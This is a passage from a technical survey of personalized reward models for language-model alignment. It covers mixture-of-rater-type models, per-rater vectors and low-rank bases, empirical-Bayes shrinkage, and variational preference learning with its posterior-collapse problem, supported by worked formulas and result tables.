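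Under hard clustering, a rater whom EM would call type 1 with probability 0.77 counts as type 1 with certainty. This makes the types look more consistent than they are, because the method always picks the type that best matches the rater's labels. In the population with a true consistency of 0.8 and five labels per rater, hard clustering estimates 0.81. The bias is much larger when raters have no real tastes. Raters who give five random labels each are split into a "long" group and a "short" group that appear to follow their tastes 69% of the time. With 50 labels each, they still appear to do so 56% of the time.

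Park and colleagues tested their method on far richer data. From a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, they took the five busiest workers and used 5,373 labels from each. With that many labels per worker, the bias in the coin-flipper example is about half a percentage point, and soft and hard assignment are almost the same. With two clusters and the Llama 3 8B model, clustering predicted the workers' held-out choices significantly better than a pooled model did. This is good evidence that those five people differed in some stable way, but five people are too few to tell much about whether raters in general come in types.

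### Mixture-of-experts reward models

Many preference datasets contain no rater identities. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) designed *MiCRo* for such data, and let the shares of the types depend on the prompt. Later models of this kind are called mixture-of-experts reward models. Each "expert" is a separate scoring function, and a small network called the router reads the prompt x and assigns the experts weights π_k(x). The penalty for one label is

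$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^{+})-r_k(x,y^{-})\big).$$

This is the mixture likelihood with one label per rater. The router's only input is the prompt, so two people who disagree about the same pair receive the same weights. An expert can specialise only in a kind of prompt.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examines what experts learn in practice. The researchers trained models with five experts on questions from Reddit forums. They sorted the questions into academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics but did not give the models these labels. Conventional training, including the MiCRo version, gave the experts nearly equal weights on every prompt. The researchers then added penalties that push the router to favour few experts per prompt, to use all the experts overall, and to keep their judgements uncorrelated. With these penalties,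 the share of an expert's 50 most typical prompts that came from its main topic rose from 61% to 85%, while accuracy in predicting choices fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

Such experts can still be useful for an individual. In another test, Wang and colleagues froze the experts and refitted only the router to 50 labels that followed one new criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the specialised experts and by 9.6 with the conventional ones. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, the same procedure raised accuracy by only 2.5 points with the specialised experts and lowered it by 0.7 with the conventional ones. Refitting the router for one person lets the model account for who gave the rating, but it requires labels linked to that person.

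An expert's topic also doesn't show which answers it favors. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) points out that routing weights show which prompts an expert handles, but not how it scores the answers. The paper's method looks for pairs of answers where an expert has a high weight and strongly favors one answer, but it cannot guarantee that the experts match real dimensions of preference.

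*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of experts in robotics to learn from 100 crowdworkers who compared clips of simulated robots. Going from one expert to two and then four raised the trained robots' average score on walking and running tasks from 77 to 84. Without a penalty for using the experts unevenly, the router soon sent everything to one expert. The advantage over a single expert was negligible with labels from 10 workers and large with labels from 100, which suggests that disagreement between workers partly explains the advantage.

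The model was also robust to label errors. When the researchers flipped an additional 30% of the labels, robots trained with four experts kept 88% of their score, compared with 74% for a single expert. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router sends corrupted labels to a general-purpose expert. But the router receives only the clip, with no information about the label or the worker, so it can't detect which labels are corrupted. A simpler possibility is that averaging four experts reduces some of the noise, as averaging several models often does.

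Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, tested whether mixtures can sort labels into groups one at a time. They retrained MiCRo, EM-DPO and an earlier clustering method, MaxMin-RLHF, on data whose true groups they knew. One dataset ranked answers by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and the other contained choices attributed to 12 demographic profiles. The methods assigned about 27% of the rankings to the correct criterion, compared with 25% for guessing, and 18–20% of the choices to the correct profile. They predicted the profiles' choices correctly 50–53% of the time, compared with 58% for a single model that pooled all the profiles without sorting them.

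In a simulation with only two-way choices, the accuracy of sorting rankings into groups stayed close to chance for three and four groups, even with 100,000 labels. Longer rankings fixed this, so Li and colleagues lengthen real rankings by generating extra answers and placing them at the bottom. This raised sorting accuracy to 71% and 57% on the two datasets. Nobody judged the extra answers, so the method assumes that raters would have ranked them last. The comparison also sorted each ranking separately, so it doesn't test EM-DPO as designed, for raters who each have many linked labels.

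### How noise turns into a type

A mixture model doesn't require each rater type to represent a taste. EM fits whichever types make the labels most probable, and those types can reflect several kinds of noise instead.

In the simplest case, one of the types is careless raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator as having two hidden modes, labeling at random and labeling with full commitment. If we fit two types to a population in which 90% of people share one taste and 10% click at random, the second type will have reward differences near zero. Suppose the careful raters follow the shared taste 90% of the time. A rater who agrees with it in six of ten labels then has a 67% chance of being careless under the model. Someone with firm but unusual tastes that happen to match the majority six times in ten gets the same 67%.

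Two types can also have the same taste and differ only in consistency. The same paper describes a variant in which annotators differ only in scale, from 0 for random labelling to 1 for full commitment. If everybody prefers longer answers, but half choose them 90% of the time and half 60%, a two-type mixture fits perfectly. More data would confirm the two types, even though they rank every pair of answers the same way. Comparing the types' rankings would reveal this, but comparing their average rewards might not. Models of rater reliability, which a later section covers, give each rater their own consistency, so differences in consistency don't have to appear as types.

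With few labels per rater, chance patterns can look like types too. Soft assignment makes this mistake less often than hard clustering, but it still can. If an unlimited number of raters all chose at random, EM would correctly estimate a consistency of 0.5 for both the long and short types. In a finite sample, the estimate comes out above 0.5 about half the time, because some raters happened to choose the same length more often than expected. That example has only one number to fit, while a neural reward model can draw on thousands of features, some of which will separate the raters by chance.

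The result also depends on where EM starts. If both types begin with a consistency of exactly 0.5 in the earlier example, every rater is half type 1 and half type 2, so both refits are identical and nothing changes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, where they started a two-rater mixture from two copies of one model and added a tiny amount of random noise to make them differ. With more types and richer rewards, different starts can lead to different groupings. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and can stall. Their k-means baseline groups raters by the average content of the answers they preferred, so starting EM from such groups may partly reflect which questions each rater happened to receive. Running EM from many starts and checking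 whether the same people end up together is an easy safeguard, although agreement between runs doesn't rule out a careless type.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding a rater type can never make the best fit to the training labels worse, because splitting an existing type into two identical halves leaves the likelihood unchanged. Any difference between the halves that matches the training data, even an accidental one, then improves the fit. A better training fit is therefore guaranteed in principle and is not evidence that the extra type exists.

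Park and colleagues derive the trade-off for hard clustering. More clusters reduce the mismatch between each rater and their cluster's reward, but they increase estimation error because the same labels are used to estimate more rewards. The best number of clusters therefore depends on how much data there is and how people differ.

The usual remedy is to test the model on labels it did not train on. For a mixture of rater types, this means inferring each person's type from some of their labels and predicting the others. The coin flippers who appeared to follow their tastes 69% of the time would follow them only 50% of the time in a sixth label, which would reveal that the types were spurious. But this test doesn't catch every false taste. A type whose raters share a systematic error predicts new labels well, and types that differ only in consistency improve the predicted probabilities without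 changing which answer the model expects to win.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types using validation data from each of the simulated groups. Accuracy showed no trend as they added types. The average reward difference levelled off at around four types in both datasets, so they used four, although one dataset contained only three planted personalities. In practice, a developer wouldn't have validation data sorted by group. Each additional type also requires storing and training another copy of the language model.

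There may be no correct number of rater types. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences probably lie on a continuum. If raters' preference for longer responses follows a bell curve, two types approximate it crudely and five do better, and with more data, adding types will keep improving the held-out score. The number of types then reflects how finely we can divide people with the available data, and a rater near the boundary between two types fits neither well.

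## How do models condition the reward on an individual rater?

Fitting a separate reward to each rater would avoid sorting people into types, but most raters give too few labels. In the PRISM dataset, for example, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers during live conversations with language models. When Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) set aside half of each person's conversations for testing in *LoRe*, only about four labels per person remained for training.

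A reward model converts the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. Bose and colleagues used embeddings of 4,096 numbers. If a rater has that many personal weights and has given only four labels, some set of weights will almost always reproduce all four choices, even if the rater chose at random.

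Practical models therefore learn most of their parameters from everybody's labels and keep only a short rater vector for each person.

### A learned vector for each rater

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced P-RLHF, which stores one vector per rater identity. Rater i's vector is

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i,$$

where e₀ is common to everybody and o_i is a personal offset. The model puts this vector in front of the text, as if it were one more word, so it can affect how the network processes everything that follows. Training adjusts the network, e₀ and the offsets together. For someone who gave no training labels, the model uses e₀ alone.

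Each label can enter the training penalty twice, once with the rater's own vector and once with the generic vector e₀. A setting α between 0 and 1 divides the weight between them:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(e_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(e_0).$$

In the original experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 23,292 comparisons that the ten busiest workers made between Reddit summaries. They tested it on 4,921 new comparisons from the same workers and 11,373 from other workers. The table shows the percentage of choices that each version predicted correctly.

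| Reward model | Ten training workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.27 | 59.20 |
| One vector per worker, personal penalty only (α = 1) | 58.59 | 57.10 |
| One vector per worker, both penalties (α = 0.5) | 61.72 | 60.65 |
| Weighted mix of five shared vectors, both penalties (α = 0.5) | 59.66 | 59.90 |

The model with only the personal penalty did worse than the pooled model. Li and colleagues suggest that the generic penalty prevents overfitting to individual workers. With both penalties, accuracy on the ten workers rose by 1.45 points, or about 71 comparisons, but it rose by the same amount on the other workers, for whom the model had no personal vector. A better generic model would explain both gains, so the experiment provides little evidence that the vectors captured the ten workers' tastes.

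### Shared features with personal weights

P-RLHF has no quick way to learn a newcomer's tastes, because a rater's vector acts through the whole network. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, made the personal part as simple as possible. Their model learns a set of shared reward features φ(x, y), and rater h's reward is a weighted sum of them:

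$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot w_h.$$

Nobody names the features in advance. Training finds whichever features best explain the labels when each rater can weight them differently, and it needs only the labels and a code showing which ones came from the same person. Fitting a new rater takes three steps:

1. The new rater compares a few pairs of answers.
2. With the features frozen, the model computes the difference z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) for each pair.
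3. Logistic regression finds the weights w that make the rater's choices most probable, given that the probability of choosing A is σ(w·z).

This problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as it can with EM. Variational preference learning replaces the third step with a neural network that infers the vector from the labels.

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each rater liked or disliked each property and always chose the answer with the higher total. The model learned 32 features of its own from about 61,000 pairs labelled by 60 raters, without being given the 13 properties. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new raters.

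| Labels from each new rater | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model, with no personalisation, scored 62.6%. Personal weights did worse than this when fitted to five labels and clearly better when fitted to ten. The researchers also fitted personal weights to the pooled model's features, which gave only 62.9% after ten labels. They conclude that features learned without rater identities miss the differences between people. The low score may also be because this version had to fit 1,024 weights per person instead of 32.

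The simulated raters never made mistakes, so all their disagreement was taste. The experiment shows that the model can find tastes of this form, but not that it can separate them from error. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the raters. They trained on all but one, then adapted to the one left out with 50 labels. The adapted model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but these raters were also perfectly consistent.

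Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to divide a labelling budget between raters. They bound the gap between a model's average penalty on its training labels and its average over the whole population. With m raters giving n labels each, the main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)},$$

where B is the variance of the penalty between raters and W is the variance within a rater. More labels per person reduce only the W part. If B were 0.04 and W were 0.17, the quantity under the root would be 0.00021 for 1,000 raters giving one label each, and 0.00057 for 100 raters giving ten each. The bound is smallest with one label per rater. But a developer who followed this literally couldn't learn personal rewards, because single two-way choices do not identify the distribution of tastes. The bound describes how well the sampled raters represent the population,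 not how well the data determine each rater's weights.

### The low-rank form

Bose and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same design. Their low-rank reward model, LoRe, keeps the embedding e(x, y) of an existing reward model and writes rater u's reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \underbrace{e(x,y)^{\top}}_{\text{embedding}}\;\underbrace{V}_{\text{shared basis}}\;\underbrace{w_u}_{\text{personal weights}}.$$

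Each of the K columns of the basis V is a direction in the embedding space and gives every answer one score. The rater's K weights combine these scores into a reward. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 raters and K = 8, the model has 32,768 shared numbers and 8,000 personal ones. Giving every rater a separate weight for each embedding number would require about 4.1 million weights. Recommendation systems use the same kind of factorisation to predict ratings from people who have each rated only a few items.

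LoRe requires a rater's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. A rater with weight 1 on one direction belongs to a single rater type, as in a mixture model, and any other rater is a blend of types. Training fits the basis and all the weights together. For a new rater, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and learns only the K weights.

In one simulation, Bose and colleagues fitted LoRe to 1,000 new raters, using nine labels from each. It correctly predicted 93.3% of their choices, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. The simulated rewards were non-negative blends of ten reward models' scores, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. Bose and colleagues also reported large gains on PRISM, but Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a formatting bug in the released code had inflated the accuracy.

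### Why single basis directions have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to inspect each column of V and give it a name, such as "length" or "warmth". Suppose a basis really does consist of a length direction v₁ and a formality direction v₂, and a rater has weights 3 and 1. Replace the basis with v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, and change the rater's weights to 2 and 1. Then

$$2(v_1+v_2) + 1(v_1-v_2) = 3v_1 + v_2,$$

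so the rater's reward for every answer is the same as before. More generally, for any invertible K × K matrix R,

$$V w_u = (VR)(R^{-1}w_u).$$

The change of basis can be a rotation, a stretch or both. It leaves every prediction for every rater the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two bases.

Eldagla and colleagues point out that choosing R suitably can give a column any degree of similarity to a named concept. The rater vectors also depend on the choice of R. Doubling one basis direction halves every rater's weight on it, which can change which two raters appear most alike. The data can determine the product V w_u, the rater's overall direction in the embedding space, so comparisons between raters should use that product.

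LoRe's restrictions on the weights rule out many of these changes, but usually not all. For example, with two basis directions, every rater lies on the line segment between them. If no rater is at either end, we can move the ends outwards and adjust the weights without changing any rater's reward.

### Why the sign of the weights matters

Suppose some raters like long answers and others dislike them. If weights can be negative, one length direction can represent both groups, with a weight of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If weights must be non-negative, one direction can represent only one of the groups. In LoRe with K = 1, each rater's weights must sum to one, so every rater has a weight of 1 and the model is a pooled reward model.

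Eldagla and colleagues showed this with 60 simulated raters who liked some features of an answer and disliked others. With one basis direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about chance. Their version, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. LoRe reached 88.8% with two directions because it could use a direction v and its opposite, −v. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.5v, and swapping them gives −0.5v.

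The restriction matters less in models with more directions, because K + 1 directions with non-negative weights can represent any tastes that K directions with unrestricted weights can, provided the directions are long enough to cover the strongest tastes. Even so, it is a strange assumption for a model of disagreement. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) also drops it when fitting a basis to simulated annotators.

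### Pulling each rater towards the average

The simulated newcomers with five labels did worse than a pooled model because their weights depended on those five labels alone. A mixed-effects model avoids this by splitting each rater's weights into a population term and a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u.$$

Training penalises large deviations from the population term, so a rater with few labels stays close to it. P-RLHF's vectors also combine a population term with a deviation for each rater, but its training does not directly penalise the deviations.

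The right amount of pull depends on how much people really differ. Take population III again, where half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. Suppose one rater judges the pair n times without remembering earlier choices, and picks A in a fraction ȳ of them. There are two simple ways to estimate this rater's own probability p:

- **The rater's own average, ȳ.** It is correct on average but varies by chance. Its variance is σ²/n, where σ² = 0.17 is the within-person variance.
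- **The population average, μ = 0.7.** It ignores the rater's taste. Its expected squared error is the between-person variance, τ² = 0.04.

A blend gives weight a to the rater's own average and 1 − a to the population's. Its expected squared error is

$$a^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives aσ²/n = (1 − a)τ², and therefore

$$a = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

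The shrinkage formula gives a weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.085) = 0.32 after two labels and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.017) = 0.70 after ten.

| Labels | Weight on own average | Squared error, own average | Squared error, population average | Squared error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.170 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.003 |

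When a rater has given only two labels, those labels predict their taste less accurately than other raters' labels do, but the blend is more accurate than either source alone. The blend weights the two sources equally when the rater has given σ²/τ² labels, or about four.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) connects the formula to statistical work from the 1970s and 1980s and uses it to correct for differences in how raters use a numerical scale. In practice, τ² is unknown, so the method estimates it from the same data by taking the variance of the raters' separate estimates and subtracting the part that chance would produce. This approach is known as empirical Bayes. If everyone in population III gave ten labels, their averages would have a variance of 0.057. Chance accounts for 0.017 of this, which leaves 0.04 as the estimate of τ². For coin flippers, chance accounts for all of the variance, so the estimate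 is close to zero and the model gives every rater nearly the same reward.

Shrinkage minimises the average error across people, but it can be unfair to individuals. The further a person's taste is from the average, the more labels it takes for the estimate to come close. Raters in population III who choose A half the time would get an average estimate of 0.64 after two labels and 0.56 after ten. The formula also uses only the two variances, ignoring the shape of the population. For a rater who picks A in nine of ten labels, it gives 0.84. A mixture model given the two types would give 0.89, because it would place this rater in the more decided half with near certainty.

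The same pull applies to the weights in a reward model. Suppose a new rater picks the longer answer in all four pairs, and the length feature differs by 1 in each pair. Without a penalty, logistic regression raises the weight on length without limit, so the predicted chance that the rater will choose the longer answer approaches 100%. If personal deviations are instead assumed to follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 around a population weight of zero, the best weight is about 1.04, which gives a 74% chance of choosing the longer answer. With 20 such choices out of 20, the chance would be 89%.

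In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a mixed-effects reward to predict which generated images people would choose. They tested it on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of such choices. For users with 31 to 60 training labels, the model predicted 77.1% of new choices correctly. Accuracy fell to 76.4% without the population term and to 69.3% when everyone had the same weights. Most of the gain therefore came from personal weights. Pooling through the population term added little, roughly as the shrinkage formula would lead us to expect for users with this many labels.

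### When rater vectors memorise and when they generalise

Barreto and colleagues distinguish between predicting known raters' choices on new prompts and predicting new raters' choices. A model can fail at both while fitting its training labels almost perfectly. They warn that a shared-feature model with too many features can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, which again leaves too few labels to train each one. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted LoRe on corrected data, it predicted 99.5% of its training labels but only 61% of held-out ones.

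The shared part can also memorise. Suppose many labels involve the same answer A, which beat B and C in training. If the test set compares A with D, a model can predict the result from A's past wins without capturing why raters prefer A. To prevent this in their simulation, Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts together with all their answers.

Every simulated rater also judged answers from the same pool. If each rater had seen only answers written to suit them, a single direction shared across raters could have predicted their choices by detecting which answers had been written for a rater. The model would have looked personalised without representing any difference between people. Real datasets carry a similar risk when people write their own prompts, because a rater's vector can represent the subjects they ask about instead of what they like in an answer.

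Predicting new raters' choices also requires the shared features to cover their tastes. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy on new raters improved as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100. Accuracy fell when the training raters came from a population with a different balance of likes and dislikes than the new raters, though a pooled model's accuracy fell much more. If everyone has the same preferences, a personalised model has no advantage and may need more data to reach the same accuracy as a pooled one.

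A new rater may also care about something that no training rater cared about. If the shared features don't capture humour, for example, no set of weights can represent a taste for it, and more labels from this rater won't help. The model will treat the rater's choices based on humour as inconsistent, and so count a real taste as error.

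## How does variational preference learning infer a rater's tastes, and why does it sometimes fail?

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, uses a neural network called the encoder instead of a separate fit for each new rater. The encoder takes a few of the rater's labelled pairs, called the context, and outputs a rater vector and a measure of uncertainty. By training on many raters, it learns what a rater's choices usually imply about the next one.

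### From labelled pairs to a reward

In the version for language models, predicting a choice takes five steps:

1. A language model turns each context pair into two embeddings, one for the prompt with the chosen answer and one for the prompt with the rejected answer.
2. A small network combines the two embeddings into a summary of that choice.
3. An attention layer merges the summaries, so the number of context pairs can vary. The encoder then outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the rater vector z.
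4. The model draws z at random from bell curves with these means and variances.
5. The reward model receives z along with the embedding of a new prompt and answer, and outputs a reward r(x, y, z).

VPL stores nothing about individual raters, so a newcomer who labels a few pairs gets a vector without any further training.

### The training objective

A mixture model adds up the probability of a rater's choices over K types. When z can take any value, the sum becomes an integral that has no exact solution for a neural reward model. VPL therefore maximises a quantity that is easier to compute and, with β = 1, is a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels:

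$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_i)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+},z)-r(x,y^{-},z)\big)\Big]}_{\text{label prediction}}\;-\;\beta\,\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}$$

Training averages this over raters and labels. C_i is rater i's context, and q(z | C_i) is the posterior, the distribution the encoder outputs. The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of the rater's choice, averaged over draws of z from the posterior. The prior p(z) is the distribution assumed for a rater whose labels the model has not seen, usually a standard normal distribution for each number in z. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

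For one number with mean μ and standard deviation s, the divergence from a standard bell curve is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero if the encoder returns the prior, with μ = 0 and s = 1, and about 2.3 if μ = 2 and s = 0.5. Much like shrinkage, this penalty keeps a rater's estimate near the average unless the labels justify moving it away.

Whether encoding a rater's camp in the vector is worthwhile depends on how many labels the vector helps predict. In the two-camps population, where raters follow their taste 90% of the time, the average prediction penalty is 0.69 per label if the camp is unknown and 0.33 if it is known, a saving of 0.37. But a vector that identifies the camp has an average divergence of at least ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, encoding the camp is worthwhile if the vector helps predict eight labels, which saves 2.9, but not if it helps predict only one. In their language experiments,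 Poddar and colleagues used each draw of z to predict a single new label and set β to 0.0001 or zero.

### Rescaling rewards and choosing questions

Rewards can have very different scales for different values of z, which causes trouble when a single system trains on everybody's rewards. Poddar and colleagues replace an answer's reward with its average probability of beating a sample of other answers, given the same z. Suppose one rater's rewards for three answers are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20. Comparing each answer with the other two gives average winning probabilities of 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81 for the first rater, and almost exactly 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. This reduces the second rater's range from ten times the first's to 1.6 times. The remaining difference may reflect stronger tastes or more careful labelling, and rescaling doesn't distinguish between them.

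The encoder can also help developers choose which pairs to show a new rater. The method calculates how much the answers to each candidate set of pairs are expected to narrow the distribution of z, and selects the set that is expected to narrow it most. This calculation happens once, after training. In simulated robot tasks, the selected pairs performed as well as random ones with half as many labels. The method fails if the encoder ignores the labels and gives everyone the same distribution, because every set of pairs then appears equally uninformative.

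### The original experiments

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of people with known, differing tastes, so they simulated two raters from UltraFeedback, which scores answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One rater always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. They removed every pair on which the two raters agreed or were undecided, leaving about 4,000 pairs labelled by each rater. The encoder received eight context pairs from the same filtered data.

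With embeddings from GPT-2, a small language model, VPL predicted 74.75% of choices correctly, compared with 49.84% for a pooled model and 49.57% for a distributional one. With Llama 2 7B, VPL scored 76.41% and the pooled model 47.17%. VPL's advantage was smaller with four raters, one for each of four qualities, where it scored 61.49% and the pooled model 53.48%. In that test, the researchers removed only the pairs on which all four raters agreed, so some context labels could not distinguish one rater from another.

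The pooled model scored about 50% in the two-rater test because the researchers kept only pairs that the two raters labeled oppositely, so any model that ignores the rater is right for exactly one of them on each pair. VPL's 25-point advantage therefore comes from a test in which every pair is a disagreement and every context label helps identify the rater. In the human datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, such disagreements were a minority of pairs.

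These raters, like Barreto and colleagues' simulated ones, never made mistakes. Because β was zero in the UltraFeedback experiments, the encoder could also move any distance from the prior without penalty. The main result shows that an encoder can recognise two tastes built into the data, but it doesn't test the balance the objective is supposed to strike.

In a further check using only the rater who preferred honesty, VPL scored 77.16% and the pooled model 77.04%, so adding an encoder did not lower the score when there were no differences between raters to find.

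### Flipped context labels

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with less reliable raters by flipping some of the context labels after training. VPL still beat the pooled model with 25% of the labels flipped, but did no better than the pooled model with 50% flipped.

This is how a method that averages over random noise should behave. Suppose the two raters disagree on every context pair, and the encoder takes a majority vote, guessing at random on ties. With 25% of labels flipped, it identifies the right rater 75% of the time from two labels and 93% of the time from eight. Poddar and colleagues also found that longer contexts helped when labels were noisy. With 50% flipped, the labels are random, so a longer context doesn't help.

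Systematic error is different because it doesn't average out. A rater might want honest answers but be unable to spot false claims, and so pick the more helpful answer every time. In the two-rater dataset, her labels would be identical to those of the rater who values helpfulness. VPL would place her firmly with that rater after eight labels, and even more firmly after eighty. Randomly flipping labels can't test for this kind of error. The experiment also left the training labels clean, so it doesn't show whether VPL can learn what the tastes are from raters who make mistakes.

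### When the reward model ignores the vector

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse. The encoder outputs the same distribution for every rater, and the reward model makes its predictions without using the vector. It therefore predicts the same rewards for every rater, as a pooled model would.

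Two causes have been suggested for this collapse. First, the labels are noisy and the texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the encoder's output is unstable during training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Any departure from the prior then adds to the penalty without improving predictions. Second, the reward model already receives the full prompt and answer, so it can predict many choices without knowing the rater. In the runs that collapsed, the encoder's means and variances carried some information at first, then drifted to the prior's values.

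Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units. For each number in the rater vector, they calculate the encoder's mean for every rater in the test set. The number counts as active if the variance of these means is above 0.005. If no number is active, the encoder gives every rater practically the same vector.

The researchers trained VPL and their own method, swap-guided preference learning, on two-type and four-type data from UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with Llama 3.2 3B, with the percentage of active units in brackets.

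| Data | Penalty weight β | Pooled | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 0.0000003 | 62.3 | 62.0 (0) | 62.6 (73) |
| Two types | 0.000003 | 62.3 | 62.4 (88) | 63.3 (93) |
| Two types | 0.00003 | 62.3 | 62.3 (14) | 62.7 (70) |
| Four types | 0.0000003 | 57.1 | 56.9 (0) | 61.5 (77) |
| Four types | 0.000003 | 57.1 | 57.0 (0) | 61.6 (82) |
| Four types | 0.00003 | 57.1 | 57.0 (0) | 61.6 (77) |

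On the four-type data, VPL collapsed at every setting and matched the pooled model at about 57%, while the swap-guided method reached about 62%. The larger Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

An excessive penalty probably doesn't explain the collapse. Even at the highest of these weights, identifying which of two camps a rater belongs to would add only about 0.00002 to the penalty. On the two-type data, VPL collapsed completely at the weakest penalty, but not when the penalty was ten times as strong. This fits Kim and Kim's account, in which collapse starts with unstable training.

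The two-type results also show that a vector can be active without being useful. At the middle setting, 88% of VPL's units were active, yet its accuracy was only 0.1 points above the pooled model's. For example, the encoder's means can vary with the subjects of the context pairs without helping to predict a rater's choices. Counting active units can therefore reveal a collapse, but a high count isn't evidence that the model has inferred any rater's tastes.

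### The mirrored rater

To find out what a working encoder does differently, Kim and Kim trained VPL on a simpler dataset from the original work, with two simulated raters who both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every context pair, to imitate a rater who always makes the opposite choice. The swap didn't change the encoder's output in a collapsed run, but in a successful run it reversed the signs of the means and left the variances unchanged.

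Swap-guided preference learning turns this pattern into a training target. Write μ and ℓ for the means and log-variances of the real rater, and μ′ and ℓ′ for those of the mirrored one. The method adds the penalty

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The constant η sets the weight of the second part. If the encoder disregards which answer won, μ′ equals μ and the first part takes its maximum value of 1. If the means reverse exactly, it is zero. The real and mirrored contexts contain the same texts, so an encoder that responds only to their subjects can't lower the first part.

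The method also reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. To do this, it splits part of the encoder's output into two components. One reverses under the swap and shifts the values of z, while the other stays the same and stretches them. The reward model also uses z to rescale and shift each answer's embedding, instead of receiving z as extra input.

The mirrored penalty by itself barely improves accuracy. Adding it to VPL on the four-type data made 46% of the smaller model's units active but raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%. Removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by 3.0 points with the smaller model and 0.1 points with the larger one. The reshaping step had a more consistent effect. When Kim and Kim kept the flexible distribution but stopped separating the two components, accuracy fell by about two points with both models.

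They also flipped 25% of the preference pairs in the four-type data. The swap-guided method still scored 61.4%, compared with 61.6% without flips. These errors were random, as in the original test. Mirroring does not protect against systematic error, because a consistently mistaken rater has a mirror image just as a rater with an unusual taste does.

### Why the two-type scores changed so much

VPL's advantage on UltraFeedback data with two types of rater was 25 points in the original paper but only 0.1 points in Kim and Kim's. The most likely reason for much of the drop is that the later dataset kept pairs on which the two types agree.

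Kim and Kim do not mention removing pairs on which the types agree, and their figures suggest that they didn't. Their four-type set has exactly twice as many training samples as their two-type set (111,272 against 55,636), so each type contributes the same number in both. In the original work, by contrast, removing these pairs left about 4,000 pairs per rater with two types and about 7,500 with four. The pooled model's score is stronger evidence. If two equally common types gave opposite labels to every pair, a pooled model would score 50%. It scored 62%, so the types must agree on at least about a quarter of the test pairs, even if the model predicts all of those correctly. If it gets 77% of them right, as in the original single-taste check, the share is about 45%.

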